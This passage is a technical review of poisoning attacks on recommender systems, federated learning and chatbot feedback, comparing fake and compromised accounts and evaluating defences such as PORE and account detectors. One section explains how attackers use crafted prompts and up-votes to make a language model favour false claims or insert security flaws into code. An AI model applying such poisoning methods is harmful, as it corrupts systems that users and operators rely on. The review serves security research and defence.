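The attacker could alter 10% of the sequences, with at most two replacements in each film history and one in each beauty-product history. On MovieLens 1M, this means 604 people and up to 1,208 replaced interactions, or about 0.12% of the data. Even so few edits fall outside any guarantee that covers only added accounts.

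A program trained by reinforcement learning picks the positions. Its reward is higher when it places the target among dissimilar items and when the surrounding items vary from one position to another, so that the recommender will associate the target with many different tastes. The reward also penalises changes that alter the recommender's overall representation of a user's history. The program trains first only to make the attack effective, then with this penalty added.

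The table shows the share of users whose top ten included the target, an item of middling popularity. "Best rival" is whichever of five other attacks did best in that row. MovieLens 20M is a larger set of film ratings, with 138,493 users.

| Data and recommender | No attack | Best rival | CREAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M, NARM | 1.74% | 10.69% | 14.28% |
| MovieLens 1M, BERT4Rec | 1.28% | 10.65% | 14.92% |
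| Beauty, NARM | 0.33% | 7.51% | 15.04% |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.00% | 1.09% | 26.01% |
| MovieLens 20M, NARM | 2.15% | 22.07% | 30.41% |
| MovieLens 20M, BERT4Rec | 0.46% | 24.31% | 26.28% |

The gain is more than ten percentage points in every row. Since the attacker altered only 10% of histories, the attack must have affected users whose records it didn't change. CREAT also beat all its rivals, though not always by the "over 20%" that Su and colleagues claim; its lead in the last row is 8%.

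The paper also reports conflicting figures for the complete attack. In the main results, its hit ratio is 14.28% on MovieLens 1M with NARM and 15.04% on the beauty data. In a test that removes parts of the reward one by one, the figures for the complete attack are 1.57% and 56.33%. The researchers do not explain the differences, so it is hard to use this test to judge what each part contributes. In a separate test, a defence that trains the recommender on altered histories cut CREAT's effect by a little over a quarter. It cut the effect of rival attacks by more, but even the smaller reduction is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that no effective defence exists.

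The biggest gap in the comparison is that no attack in the table uses fake accounts. For fairness, Su and colleagues gave all five attacks, including one that other researchers had designed for poisoning, the same access to genuine histories. The results therefore show that CREAT uses that access better than the others do, but not whether the access is more useful than a supply of fake accounts.

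A simple experiment would be to leave the original sequences in place and add the altered ones as new accounts, so that the platform trains on D ∪ S′. In the earlier click-based example, fake accounts promoted an item almost as well as edits to genuine histories did, because promotion depends mainly on what the attacker adds. If the same holds here, 604 fake accounts would achieve most of CREAT's effect, and altering real records would matter mainly for avoiding detection.

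### Which kind of access is more realistic?

Su and colleagues justify pollution by saying that poisoning can be impractical, since it needs either access to many users' accounts or numerous fake profiles. The more common view is that real users' histories are harder to attack. In their 2022 paper, Yue and colleagues say attackers carry out pollution through "security breaches" such as malware, forged requests or tampering with web pages.

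The objection to mass access also applies to CREAT, because 10% of users' histories is a lot to access. On a site with a million users, that would be 100,000 people. Many fake-account studies assume 1% or less, which would be at most 10,000 accounts. CREAT needs few changes per person, but the attacker still has to gain access to each person's history.

The website experiments do not provide the access that CREAT needs, either. A forged request adds a view or a search, whereas CREAT replaces a past interaction. The new view would normally carry today's date, while CREAT may put the target in the middle of a years-old history. CREAT also has to read each user's history to decide where the target should go, and a forged request does not by itself reveal that history. To do all this, an attacker would probably need write access to the platform's database, or malware that changes people's clicks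 over a long period. The 2021 attack, which only adds items to the end of a history, is much closer to what Xing and colleagues achieved.

Nobody in this dispute has estimated what it would cost an attacker to gain access to real users' records. In their 2021 paper, Yue and colleagues assume that malware can add items to users' histories and treat the malware itself as a cybersecurity problem outside their research. Su and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can build a surrogate model, but this explains how the attacker learns about the recommender, not how they change 604 people's records. Researchers who assume that attackers use fake accounts rarely estimate the cost of those accounts either.

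Researchers also disagree about how many people forged requests can reach. Fang and colleagues thought the method was hard to use on many people, while Xing and colleagues argued that a page on a popular website could reach a large number of victims. Both could be right, depending on how much traffic the attacker can get. If one visitor in five is logged in to the platform, reaching 100,000 of its users takes at least 500,000 visitors, and the attacker cannot easily choose which users are reached. Tampering at a busy router could also reach many people, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a platform could notice many users at one internet address all watching the same video.

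Comparing the costs requires knowing how many fake accounts would match CREAT's effect on the same recommender. If 60 were enough on MovieLens 1M, CREAT would be cheaper only if altering one real history cost less than about a tenth as much as a fake account. If it took 6,000, CREAT would be cheaper even if altering each history cost nine times as much as a fake account. Without that number and the missing prices, neither side has shown that its attacker is more practical.

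### Hijacked accounts and paid customers

The formal add-only definition requires genuine users' rows to stay unchanged, M′(u,i) = M(u,i), and allows at most e new rows. A forged view in Ana's history clearly violates this equality, but other cases are harder to classify.

Suppose an attacker takes over Ben's account in the toy shop and rates the lamp 5. Ben's old ratings remain, and the attacker has opened no new accounts, so the limit of e is not exceeded. But the equality fails because Ben's blank cell for the lamp has changed. One could avoid this by counting Ben as a fake user from the moment he loses control of the account. His row would then count towards e, and the attacker could put anything in it. However, the set of genuine users would lose a member, and Ben's real ratings of the stove and the novel would be in a row that the definition lets the attacker control entirely. A row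 containing ratings from both Ben and the attacker does not fit the definition well, and the problem gets worse if Ben continues to shop.

Ben's real history also helps the attacker. A fake account needs filler items to resemble the users it is meant to influence, but Ben's account already reflects his tastes. A detector that looks for unnatural rating patterns will find mostly natural ones in his account. An attacker could get some of the same benefit by opening an account and using it normally for a year before the attack. That attack would still be add-only, because the attacker would have created every interaction in the account's row.

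An attacker could also pay account owners to change their own records. In one of their YouTube tests, Xing and colleagues uploaded two videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. After 65 views of one and 68 of the other, YouTube had linked the videos closely enough that a planted view of the first led it to recommend the second. Tokens and encryption would not stop paid viewers from doing what these volunteers did, because no one would be forging requests or tampering with pages.

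If paid participants use their existing accounts, the equality fails, as it does for a hijacked account. Here, though, the platform may struggle to tell which interactions are false. The definition assumes that a genuine user's interactions are genuine, but genuine users can be paid to produce false ones. If they open new accounts for the job, the equality holds and each account counts towards e. This is an ordinary add-only attack, although a real person controls each "fake" account and could pass an identity check.

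Such clicks may be cheap. Xing and colleagues found offers of 40,000 YouTube views for $15 and 10,000 subscribers for $30, at 2013 prices. It is unclear from these prices whether people or programs did the viewing, or how much it would cost to change a particular person's history. But an attacker may be able to buy interactions without choosing between opening accounts and stealing them.

The anonymous visits to the 360 App Market are a working example of an attack without an account. If each session counts as a new row, the equality holds, but capping the number of registered accounts does not limit e.

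## Fake and hijacked participants in federated learning and chatbot feedback

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares fake and compromised devices on the same system, with a stated price for each, which the recommender studies above do not do. It studies federated learning, in which people's devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In one of its tests, one compromised device and 249 fake ones did nearly as much damage as 200 compromised devices, at an eightieth of the price.

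### Sending an update instead of a row

Google's keyboard app Gboard uses federated learning to predict the next word, and Apple's Siri uses it to recognise speech. Each participating device is a client. In every round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each of them trains it a little further on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called an update. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, write the server's step as

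w_(t+1) = w_t + η · A(g_1, …, g_n),

where w_t is the model's parameters after t rounds, g_i is the update from client i, η sets the step size and A is the rule for combining updates. The simplest rule takes their average.

An attacker who controls a client can train it on false data, as a fake account does in a recommender. An attacker who also controls the client's software can skip the training and send any numbers as the update. This gives the attacker more options, because some updates could not result from any data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two inputs. Its derivative is always 0 or 1, so an attacker can make the client report 50 by controlling its software but not by feeding it false data.

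Unlike a star rating, a client's model update has no natural limit, so a single client can move a plain average as far as the attacker likes. The attacker also sees more than a shopper can, because the server sends the current model to every client it picks. The operator never sees the clients' data, so it can't check that data for odd patterns.

The add-only limit still has a counterpart in federated learning. A fake client only adds an update to those from honest clients, whereas a compromised client replaces an honest update with a false one. Most of the work discussed here concerns attackers who want to make the model worse at everything, the equivalent of degrading a recommender's overall performance.

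### Few real devices or many fake ones

Mozaffari and colleagues describe a literature that has split in two. In some studies, the attacker takes over less than 1% of the real clients. In others, the attacker injects fake clients amounting to more than 10%. (The first figure fits newer work better than old. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote their paper partly to complain that earlier attacks assumed control of up to 25% of real clients.)

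Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of them would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone an attacker could buy and modify costs about $25, which brings the total to $6.25 billion. The attacker could instead rent or build a network of infected phones, but would then have to keep evading anti-malware checks and pay engineers to update the malicious code as the app changes. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could steal their logins or commit bank fraud instead. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider 0.1% of clients a realistic maximum for an attacker who falsifies data, and 0.01% for one who falsifies model updates.

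At these levels, they find federated learning "highly robust" even when the server simply averages the updates. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, false data from 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and false updates from 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. On a set of handwritten characters, however, false updates from 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, and few operators would call a system robust if it lost ten percentage points. Their case is stronger for servers that use a more careful rule than averaging, where attacks from even 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most of their tests.

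They exclude fake clients by assumption, arguing that an operator with millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning.

Cao and Gong think this misses the easier attack. Free software can simulate many Android phones on one computer, and the attacker has full control of each and no anti-malware program to avoid. Fake clients have no real data, so the attack uses only the model that the server sends out. Every fake client submits

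g_i = λ(w′ − w_t),

where w′ is an untrained model with random parameters and λ is a large number, by default one million. In each round, the fake clients thus pull the shared model towards the same useless one.

When a server averaged updates from 1,000 genuine clients, adding ten fake clients was enough to reduce the model's accuracy to that of guessing. Cao and Gong then had the server use the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. They also gave the server the number of fake clients, which a real operator would not know. On a dataset of shopping records, 100 fake clients still reduced accuracy by 32%, and 250 reduced it by 49%.

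The two groups disagree mainly about whether operators can keep fake clients out, and neither measured this. Mozaffari and colleagues think large services such as Gboard and Siri can, but apps built on other companies' federated-learning software may not be able to. Cao and Gong also object to judging robustness by typical results, because a single compromised client could do serious harm in the unlikely event that the server picked it near the end of training.

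### The same system attacked both ways

Mozaffari and colleagues divided CIFAR10's training images unevenly among 1,000 clients. In each of 2,000 rounds, the server picked 25 clients at random and took the median of their updates for each parameter. Without an attack, the model classified 76.05% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Malicious clients are counted as a share of all clients, including fake ones. An attacker reaches 20% by compromising 200 of the 1,000 clients or by adding 251 fake ones. In a "hybrid" attack, the attacker compromises a few clients and uses their data to generate more data for fake clients. The table shows the price of each attack and the model's accuracy under it.

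| Malicious clients | Fake only | One compromised, the rest fake | Compromised only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.94% ($53) | 49.08% ($100) | 48.01% ($5,000) |
| 10% | 49.04% ($112) | 33.53% ($111) | 33.10% ($10,000) |
| 20% | 32.78% ($251) | 13.29% ($250) | 10.61% ($20,000) |
| 30% | 25.41% ($429) | 10.03% ($429) | 10.00% ($30,000) |

The hybrid attacker gained little from compromising more than one client. At 20%, compromising three clients for $300 brought accuracy to 11.71%, and compromising five for $500 brought it to 11.49%. Results for these attacks varied by about six points between runs, so these differences could be chance, but the gap between the hybrid and fake-only attacks is far too large to be explained that way.

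In the table, about 112 fake clients did as much harm as 50 compromised ones, and 251 did as much as 100, so one compromised client did as much harm as 2.2 to 2.5 fake ones. By the earlier rule, an attacker should therefore choose fake clients whenever a compromised client costs more than about two and a half times as much. This ratio is close to the factor of two between adding and replacing in simple statistical problems, but the match may be partly luck because the two kinds of attacker here also used different methods.

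This ratio between fake and compromised clients applies only to the median. Multi-Krum, a rule that keeps updates lying close to one another and drops the rest, largely blocked the attack that used only fake clients. Under Multi-Krum, 251 fake clients lowered accuracy by 3.55 percentage points, while 100 compromised ones lowered it by 49.29. The effect also depends on the data. On the handwritten characters, divided among 3,400 clients, 850 fake clients lowered accuracy by only 5.81 points when the server used the median.

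### What the prices assume

The prices are based on the assumptions that an infected device costs $1 and that 1% of such devices have the target app. Mozaffari and colleagues have in mind traffic cameras and Wi-Fi routers. Sellers generally don't know which apps are on the devices, so an attacker who needs 200 with the target app has to buy 20,000 and discard the rest. A hybrid attacker buys 250, looks for one that has the app and installs the app on the others.

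The ranking depends heavily on the share of devices with the app, but not on the dollar price, as long as that price is the same for every device. Applying the same reasoning to other shares gives these costs for the attacks at 20%.

| Devices with the app | 251 fake | One compromised, 249 fake | 200 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $251 | $250 | $200 |
| 10% | $251 | $250 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $251 | $250 | $20,000 |
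| 0.1% | $251 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

If more than 80% of the devices had the app, as could happen with one preinstalled on every device of a brand, compromising real clients would be the cheapest of the three attacks as well as the most damaging. Nearly all of the gap between $250 and $20,000 is therefore the cost of searching for suitable devices, and it depends on the share of devices with the app, which the researchers assumed to be 1% as an example.

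The hybrid price is also an average. If each device has a 1% chance of having the app, a batch of 250 has about a 92% chance of containing at least one device with it. For the $100 attack at 5%, that chance is only 63%.

Fake clients may be cheaper than the table suggests, because an attacker can simulate them instead of buying infected devices. The hybrid attack would then cost about $100, the average price of finding one real client, plus the cost of running a computer. But all these prices are for a system with 1,000 genuine clients. An attacker would need 250 million fake clients to make up 20% of the clients on a system the size of Gboard.

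### What one real client contributes

In the hybrid attack at 20%, fake clients send 249 of every 250 false updates. The compromised client matters because its data show the attacker what honest updates look like. The attacker estimates an honest update and sends

g = g_b + γω,

where g_b is the average of the estimated honest updates, ω is a harmful direction, and γ is as large as the server's rule will let through.

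Exaggerating an update doesn't help an attacker against the median, because any value below all the honest ones moves the median equally far, however low it is. The attacker has to push each parameter in the harmful direction, and knowing which way the honest clients are pushing helps with this. Against Multi-Krum, the false updates also have to resemble honest ones. With 10% of clients malicious, a server using Multi-Krum lost 1.32 percentage points to fake clients without data, but 35.2 points when the attack also used one compromised client's data.

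The attack worked even with poor data. The compromised client had no pictures for three of the ten classes and only one picture of an aeroplane, which the attacker's image generator reproduced with some noise. Variety seems to have mattered more than quality. When Mozaffari and colleagues gave the fake clients exact copies of pictures from five compromised clients, with malicious clients at 10%, accuracy under the median fell only to 65.09%, compared with 33.48% for generated pictures. Fake clients with no pictures did more damage than those with copies, lowering accuracy to 49.04%. The researchers explain that clients with copied data produce nearly identical updates, which give the attacker little variation to use when searching for a harmful one.

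The comparison exaggerates the value of the real client, however, because the fake-only attacker used Cao and Gong's simple method while the hybrid attacker used a stronger one that adapts to the server's rule. A fairer test would give the stronger method to fake clients with invented or public pictures. Mozaffari and colleagues say that suitable public data could replace the data from compromised clients. The attacker could then perhaps do most of the same damage just by adding fake clients.

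### Federated recommenders

In a federated recommender, each person's row of the user-item matrix and their user vector p_u stay on their own device. The server keeps the item vectors q_i and adjusts them using the updates it receives. An outsider cannot copy the ratings from the server because they are not stored there.

In *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the attacker gets around this by estimating each genuine user's vector from public interactions, such as likes and comments, and the item vectors that the server sends out. The attacker then works out which changes to the item vectors would put the target in the most recommendation lists. To avoid standing out, each malicious client limits the size of each change and, in the main tests, changes at most 60 items. On MovieLens 100K, with malicious clients at 5% of users and only 1% of interactions public, the target reached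 the top five recommendations for 94% of the users who had not already seen it.

Later attackers needed fewer clients. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) targets users who have interacted with every item in a chosen set. The malicious clients invent two kinds of user, one with those items in its history and one without, and send updates that pull the target item towards the first kind and away from the second. This requires no real user's data, so fake accounts would be enough.

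On MovieLens 1M, about six malicious clients (0.1% of users) put the target item into the top five recommendations of everyone in the chosen group and 3.82% of everyone else. The attack by Rong and colleagues had no effect with so few clients. Two other older attacks reached every user, including those outside the group, which an operator would be more likely to notice.

Six accounts in an ordinary recommender could hardly achieve this, because they could only submit ratings and wait for the model to learn from them. Here they change the target's vector directly. The group may also be small, since its members must have interacted with every item in the set, and people with such similar histories are easier to reach together. The attack failed completely on both film datasets when the server took the median of the updates. However, Yan and colleagues report that the median stopped working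 once malicious clients reached 1%. Using the median also made the recommendations less accurate.

### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Companies that run chatbots let users vote answers up or down, and periodically train their models on these votes. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that people could use such feedback to make a model favour a political group or unscientific views.

An account holder has less control over training records in chatbot feedback than in a recommender. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes each record as a prompt x, an answer y and a vote f, which is 1 or −1. The user writes the prompt and casts the vote, but the model writes the answer. Users cannot change the records of other people's conversations, so an attacker can only add records.

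The attacker gets around this by choosing prompts that lead the model to write the false statement itself. In the simplest version, the attacker prompts the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one. The method works best when the model is about equally likely to pick either. If the model never picks the false statement, the attacker can't vote for it, and if it always does, the votes can change little.

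In the main experiments, each vote enters the training loss as

1 − σ( f · β · (r − z) ), with r = log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the original one give to the answer, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant and z is a baseline. To reduce the loss, training makes answers with positive votes more likely and answers with negative votes less likely.

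Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 records, of which 200 were poisoned. They then asked it questions with one true and one false answer to choose from. The rate at which the model chose a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question itself. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. A model that had merely lost its preference for the truth would pick the false answer half the time, so the 51% is weak evidence that the model came to prefer the false claim.

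Genuine votes did little to dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned records among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes are about other things and so do not counteract them. If so, the number of false votes matters more than their share, and a large user base offers less protection than one might expect.

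Open questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots, gave mixed results. When prompted to write code, the model included a planted security flaw in 60% of its solutions. But on the invented animal and the financial news, it went back to its old answers even when 2,000 of the 5,000 records were poisoned. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The attack seems better at making a model's existing bad behavior more frequent than at teaching it something new.

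The training method also mattered. With DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim about the animal only about 11% of the time and gave it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main results, but it is far below 65%. They also tested whether GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, would follow the random-choice prompt, and it gave the false statement 43% of the time. They did not train it on the votes, so the result doesn't show whether the attack would change such a model, and a company may filter suspicious votes before training.

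In chatbot feedback, the training loss does not depend on who cast a vote, so a compromised account's vote counts exactly as much as a fake account's vote on the same prompt and answer, unless the operator gives more weight to trusted users. Without such weighting, a compromised account is useful only as one more account to vote from, whereas in a recommender it is valuable partly because its real history ties it to people with similar tastes. Two hundred votes could come from one account or from 200, depending on how many votes the operator accepts from each.

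## Guarantees that hold only for a limited number of fake accounts

The number of accounts behind a set of false records matters little in chatbot feedback, but it is the most important factor for a recommender protected by PORE. Most defences work against known attacks until someone designs an attack to beat them, so Jia and colleagues built PORE to give a guarantee that holds whatever the fake accounts contain. The guarantee depends on how many rows of the matrix an attacker can influence, so it relies on the add-only limit, the assumption that attackers can add accounts but not alter real users' data. Methods that look for fake accounts also rely on this limit, because they accept or reject whole accounts.

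### Voting among many small recommenders

PORE has four steps:

1. Pick s users at random and take their complete rows from the matrix.
2. Train an ordinary recommender on those rows alone, and let it choose one or more items for each of the s users.
3. Repeat this with new random samples, up to 100,000 times.
4. For each user, count how many recommenders chose each item, and recommend the N items with the most votes.

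A fake account can influence only the recommenders whose samples contain it. If the samples are small and fake accounts are few, many recommenders are unaffected. Step 2 works with any algorithm, and Jia and colleagues tested it with an item-based method and BPR.

Each recommender votes only on the users in its own sample. On MovieLens 100K, a sample of 200 users includes any given user 21% of the time, so about 21,000 out of 100,000 recommenders vote on that user.

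### Why some recommendations must survive

Jia and colleagues call a recommender (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r items from a chosen set stay in the user's top N recommendations, no matter what ratings up to e fake accounts submit. The set can be the N items the user would see without an attack, or the items the user is known to like.

Take one user, Dev, and let p_i be the share of all possible samples whose recommender picks item i for him. The attacker adds e fake accounts to n genuine ones. The share of samples that contain no fake account is then

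τ = C(n, s) / C(n + e, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n. Recommenders trained on these clean samples vote exactly as they did before. The proof assumes the worst about the others, namely that every recommender whose sample includes both Dev and a fake account votes as the attacker wishes. Such samples make up a share

δ = s/(n + e) − τ · s/n

of the total. After the attack, an item i that Dev used to see keeps at least τ·p_i of the votes, and a rival item j has at most τ·p_j + δ. Item i therefore stays ahead if

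τ · (p_i − p_j) > δ.

On MovieLens 100K with samples of 200 users, one fake account leaves 79% of the samples clean. Item i then needs a lead of 27 percentage points among the recommenders that include Dev.

The requirement for a whole list is milder. To leave fewer than r of Dev's original items in his top N, the attacker has to get at least N − r + 1 new items into it. If each recommender picks only one item per user, the attacker has to split the votes among these new items, and the weakest gets at most an equal share. PORE's r is the largest number for which the r-th strongest original item still beats the weakest new item.

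Nobody can train a recommender on every possible sample, since MovieLens 100K alone has more than 10²⁰⁰ of them. Jia and colleagues instead trained 100,000 recommenders and estimated the vote shares with confidence intervals, chosen so that the chance of overstating r for even one user is at most 0.1%.

### Results on MovieLens

In the main experiments, each list had ten items, each recommender picked one item per user, and the samples had 200 users on MovieLens 100K and 500 on MovieLens 1M. These settings limit what PORE can guarantee even with the most favourable votes. The ceilings in the table were calculated from the theorem using these settings, not measured.

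| Fake accounts | Most items guaranteed, MovieLens 100K | Most items guaranteed, MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 20 | None | 1 of 10 |
| 30 | None | None |

The guarantee disappears completely at the 11th fake account on the smaller dataset and the 28th on the larger one, or 1.2% and 0.5% of the number of genuine users. Several attacks described earlier used more fake accounts than this. Xie and colleagues, for example, added 60 to MovieLens 1M.

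The averages that Jia and colleagues measured have to be lower than these ceilings. They hid a quarter of each user's ratings and counted how many of the hidden items were certain to stay in the user's top ten. Dividing this count by ten gives the certified precision, and dividing it by the number of hidden items gives the certified recall. Neither can exceed the ordinary precision or recall measured without an attack, which on MovieLens 100K were 33% and 18% for the item-based version. Both fall from there as fake accounts are added. Larger samples give higher certified values against a few fake accounts, but these values fall faster as more are added, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a fake account.

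An operator could cover more fake accounts by using smaller samples. With samples of 50 users, the guarantee on MovieLens 100K would cover up to about 45 fake accounts instead of 10. But a recommender trained on only 50 users has little data to learn from, and Jia and colleagues warn that small samples make the recommendations less accurate.

Without an attack, PORE cost almost nothing in accuracy. The table compares it with the same algorithms trained once on all the data.

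| Dataset and algorithm | Precision, ordinary | Precision, PORE | Recall, ordinary | Recall, PORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% | 17.6% | 17.8% |
| MovieLens 100K, BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| MovieLens 1M, item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| MovieLens 1M, BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |

These figures are for samples of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than those in the main experiments. With such samples, the guarantee would end after 6 fake accounts on the smaller dataset and 13 on the larger. Jia and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack was similar for the sample sizes they tried, so the comparison is probably fair.

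The main drawback is the amount of computation required. On a third dataset, with ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 recommenders because each took longer to train. PORE still gave a guarantee there. They had also adapted an older method for classifiers as a comparison, and it lost its guarantee after a single fake account.

An operator would also need clean data to calculate the guarantee, because r depends on how the recommenders vote before any attack. A platform that has run for years cannot be sure that its matrix is clean. Jia and colleagues suggest that the clean matrix could be a sample from the same kind of data, but someone would still have to confirm that the people in it are real users.

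### A promoter needs only one place

PORE's guarantee covers untargeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make recommendations worse in general. If nine of Dev's ten recommended items are guaranteed to stay, his recommendations remain mostly good, but the attacker's target may take the tenth place. The target could appear in every user's list this way, a hit ratio of 100%, without violating the guarantee.

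The target is certain to stay off a user's list only if all ten original items are guaranteed to remain. According to the table of ceilings, this is possible only on MovieLens 1M with one fake account, and only if the user's ten items have almost exactly equal shares of the votes. Jia and colleagues leave promotion to future work, and say the aim would be an upper limit on how many genuine users see the target. This is a large gap because most attackers in this literature want to promote something.

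### Ten altered histories or three hundred

PORE's proof assumes that no genuine user's row changes. The sampling step alone gives an idea of what would happen if some did. Suppose a platform has 1,000 genuine users and PORE uses samples of 50.

| What the attacker does | Share of samples with no false data |
|---|---|
| Adds 10 fake accounts | 60.0% |
| Alters 10 genuine histories | 59.7% |
| Adds 100 clicks to each of 3 genuine histories | 85.7% |
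| Adds 1 click to each of 300 genuine histories | About 1 in 100 million |

The first two rows are almost the same, so it makes little difference to sampling whether a false row is new or altered. The last two rows both contain 300 false clicks but have opposite results. The outcome depends on how many people's rows contain anything false, however little. CREAT, which replaces one or two items in a tenth of all histories, would leave almost no clean samples.

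This comparison is inferred from the sampling step, and the paper does not prove it. It shows that the argument for the guarantee fails, but not that the attack succeeds. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the result of every sample containing any false data, but a recommender trained on 50 long histories, 15 of which have one extra click each, may behave almost normally.

One could probably prove a version of the theorem for a limited number of altered rows. The earlier work on bagging by Jia, Cao and Gong covers modified training examples, and each user's row could count as one example. But such a theorem could not protect the people whose histories the attacker changed. Only recommenders trained on samples that include Dev vote on his list, so if his row contains a false click, every one of them was trained on it.

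### Detectors that judge whole accounts

A more common defence is to find the fake accounts and remove them before training.

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a strong recent example. It first picks out accounts that closely resemble another account or contain unusually many obscure items. A small language model is then used to assess, from the titles and descriptions of the items in each suspect's history, whether a real person could plausibly have chosen them. Li and colleagues trained the model on fake accounts from six known attacks and an equal number of genuine accounts, with a larger penalty for missing a fake account than for flagging a real user.

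They then tested it with fake accounts at 1% of genuine users. The figures are averages over the six attacks.

| Dataset | Fake accounts caught | Genuine users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 100% | 0.07% |
| News articles (MIND) | 99.44% | 0.24% |
| Amazon clothing | 99.72% | 0.51% |

SemanticShield also caught between 96.67% and 100% of the fake accounts from two attacks that were not in its training data. The older detectors in the same test did far worse. One of them wrongly flagged 17% of MovieLens users and caught 21% of the fakes.

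On a platform with a million genuine users and 1,000 fake accounts, even the small error rates in the table would mean wrongly flagging between 700 and 5,100 genuine users. An operator who deleted every flagged account might therefore remove more genuine users than fake accounts.

Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about SemanticShield and adapts to it. Such attackers have beaten other detectors. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors, not including SemanticShield, against a coordinated campaign that adjusted to feedback. The detectors caught only 26% to 35% of its fake accounts, compared with 57% to 92% for three other attacks. The published scores also imply that about half of the accounts in the test were fake and that the detectors flagged more than half of the genuine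 ones. This is worse than random guessing, so the detectors may have been poorly tuned for this test, and the result should not be read as a typical detection rate.

*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) presents a detector for fake accounts generated by language models. It combines evidence from the network of users and items, the text of reviews, and the timing of each account's activity. The paper measures success by the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most fake accounts and wrongly flags few genuine ones (1 is perfect). The detector averaged 0.870 over five attacks and four datasets, and 0.825 on accounts generated by a language-model agent. It wrongly flagged up to 4.5% of genuine users.

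Swarup and colleagues give SemanticShield a score of 0.716 on the same language-model accounts, but they may not have tested the detector that Li and colleagues built. They describe SemanticShield as comparing the text of users' reviews and as no better than chance where there are no reviews. Li and colleagues' detector reads descriptions of items, and it did best on MovieLens, which has no reviews.

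Detection also becomes harder as attacks get smaller. Mao and colleagues found that a simple detector was worse at telling fake accounts from genuine ones when fakes made up 0.05% of users than 0.1%, in every setting they tried. PORE's guarantee, by contrast, is strongest against very few fake accounts. An operator could use a detector to remove most of the fake accounts and PORE to limit the damage from the rest, but the guarantee would hold only if the detector missed no more accounts than the theorem allows.

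### No good verdict on a mixed account

Suppose an attacker adds two fake ratings to the account of a real user with 166 genuine ratings, the average per user in MovieLens 1M. A detector that can only keep or remove whole accounts must either keep the fake ratings or discard the genuine ones too.

Some systems reduce an account's influence instead of removing it. GraphRfi, introduced in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020), trains a detector and a recommender together, and uses the detector's estimate that a user is genuine as that user's weight w_u. In simplified form, the recommender minimises

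Σ w_u · (r_ui − r̂_ui)²,

where r_ui is a rating in the data and r̂_ui is the recommender's estimate of it. An account with a weight of 0.1 therefore has a tenth of the normal influence. But each user has only one weight. If the detector gives the person with the two false films a weight of 0.5, it halves the influence of those films and of all 166 genuine ratings.

GraphRfi had detection scores of at least 0.96 out of 1 against simple attacks. Two years later, *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) presented MetaC, an attack that exploits a weakness in GraphRfi's detector. The detector learns from accounts already labelled as fake or genuine, so it depends on those labels being right and on new fakes resembling old ones.

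To deal with a mixed account properly, a defence has to check individual entries. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) describes RETURN, which deletes or replaces items that rarely occur together with the rest of a user's history. But real people sometimes choose unusual things. On untampered histories, RETURN lowered the share of users whose next item appeared in their top ten recommendations from 30.6% to 25.0% on MovieLens 1M, from 17.0% to 12.5% on data from the shopping site Taobao, and from 6.1% to 5.7% on data from the music site Last.fm. The Taobao result is a loss of more than a quarter, although the paper says that RETURN can "almost maintain" performance for such users.

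### Training that tolerates false data

In robust training, the operator keeps all the data, without judging accounts or entries, and trains the recommender so that small disturbances change its output less. Yue and colleagues did this by replacing items during training with random blends of similar items. The recommender learns not to depend on the exact items in a history, which helps when an attacker has swapped a few of them. Yue and colleagues said in 2022 that they knew of no earlier defence against altered histories.

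Other methods are closer to the add-only model. APT adds simulated fake users during training, which prepares the recommender specifically for new false rows. PamaCF perturbs the vectors that represent users and items by an amount that depends on the user, and does not require the false data to come from separate accounts. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024), which introduced PamaCF, reports that the method raised recall by an average of 14% over the undefended recommender. In the same tests, two detection-based methods made recommendations worse because they misjudged some users.

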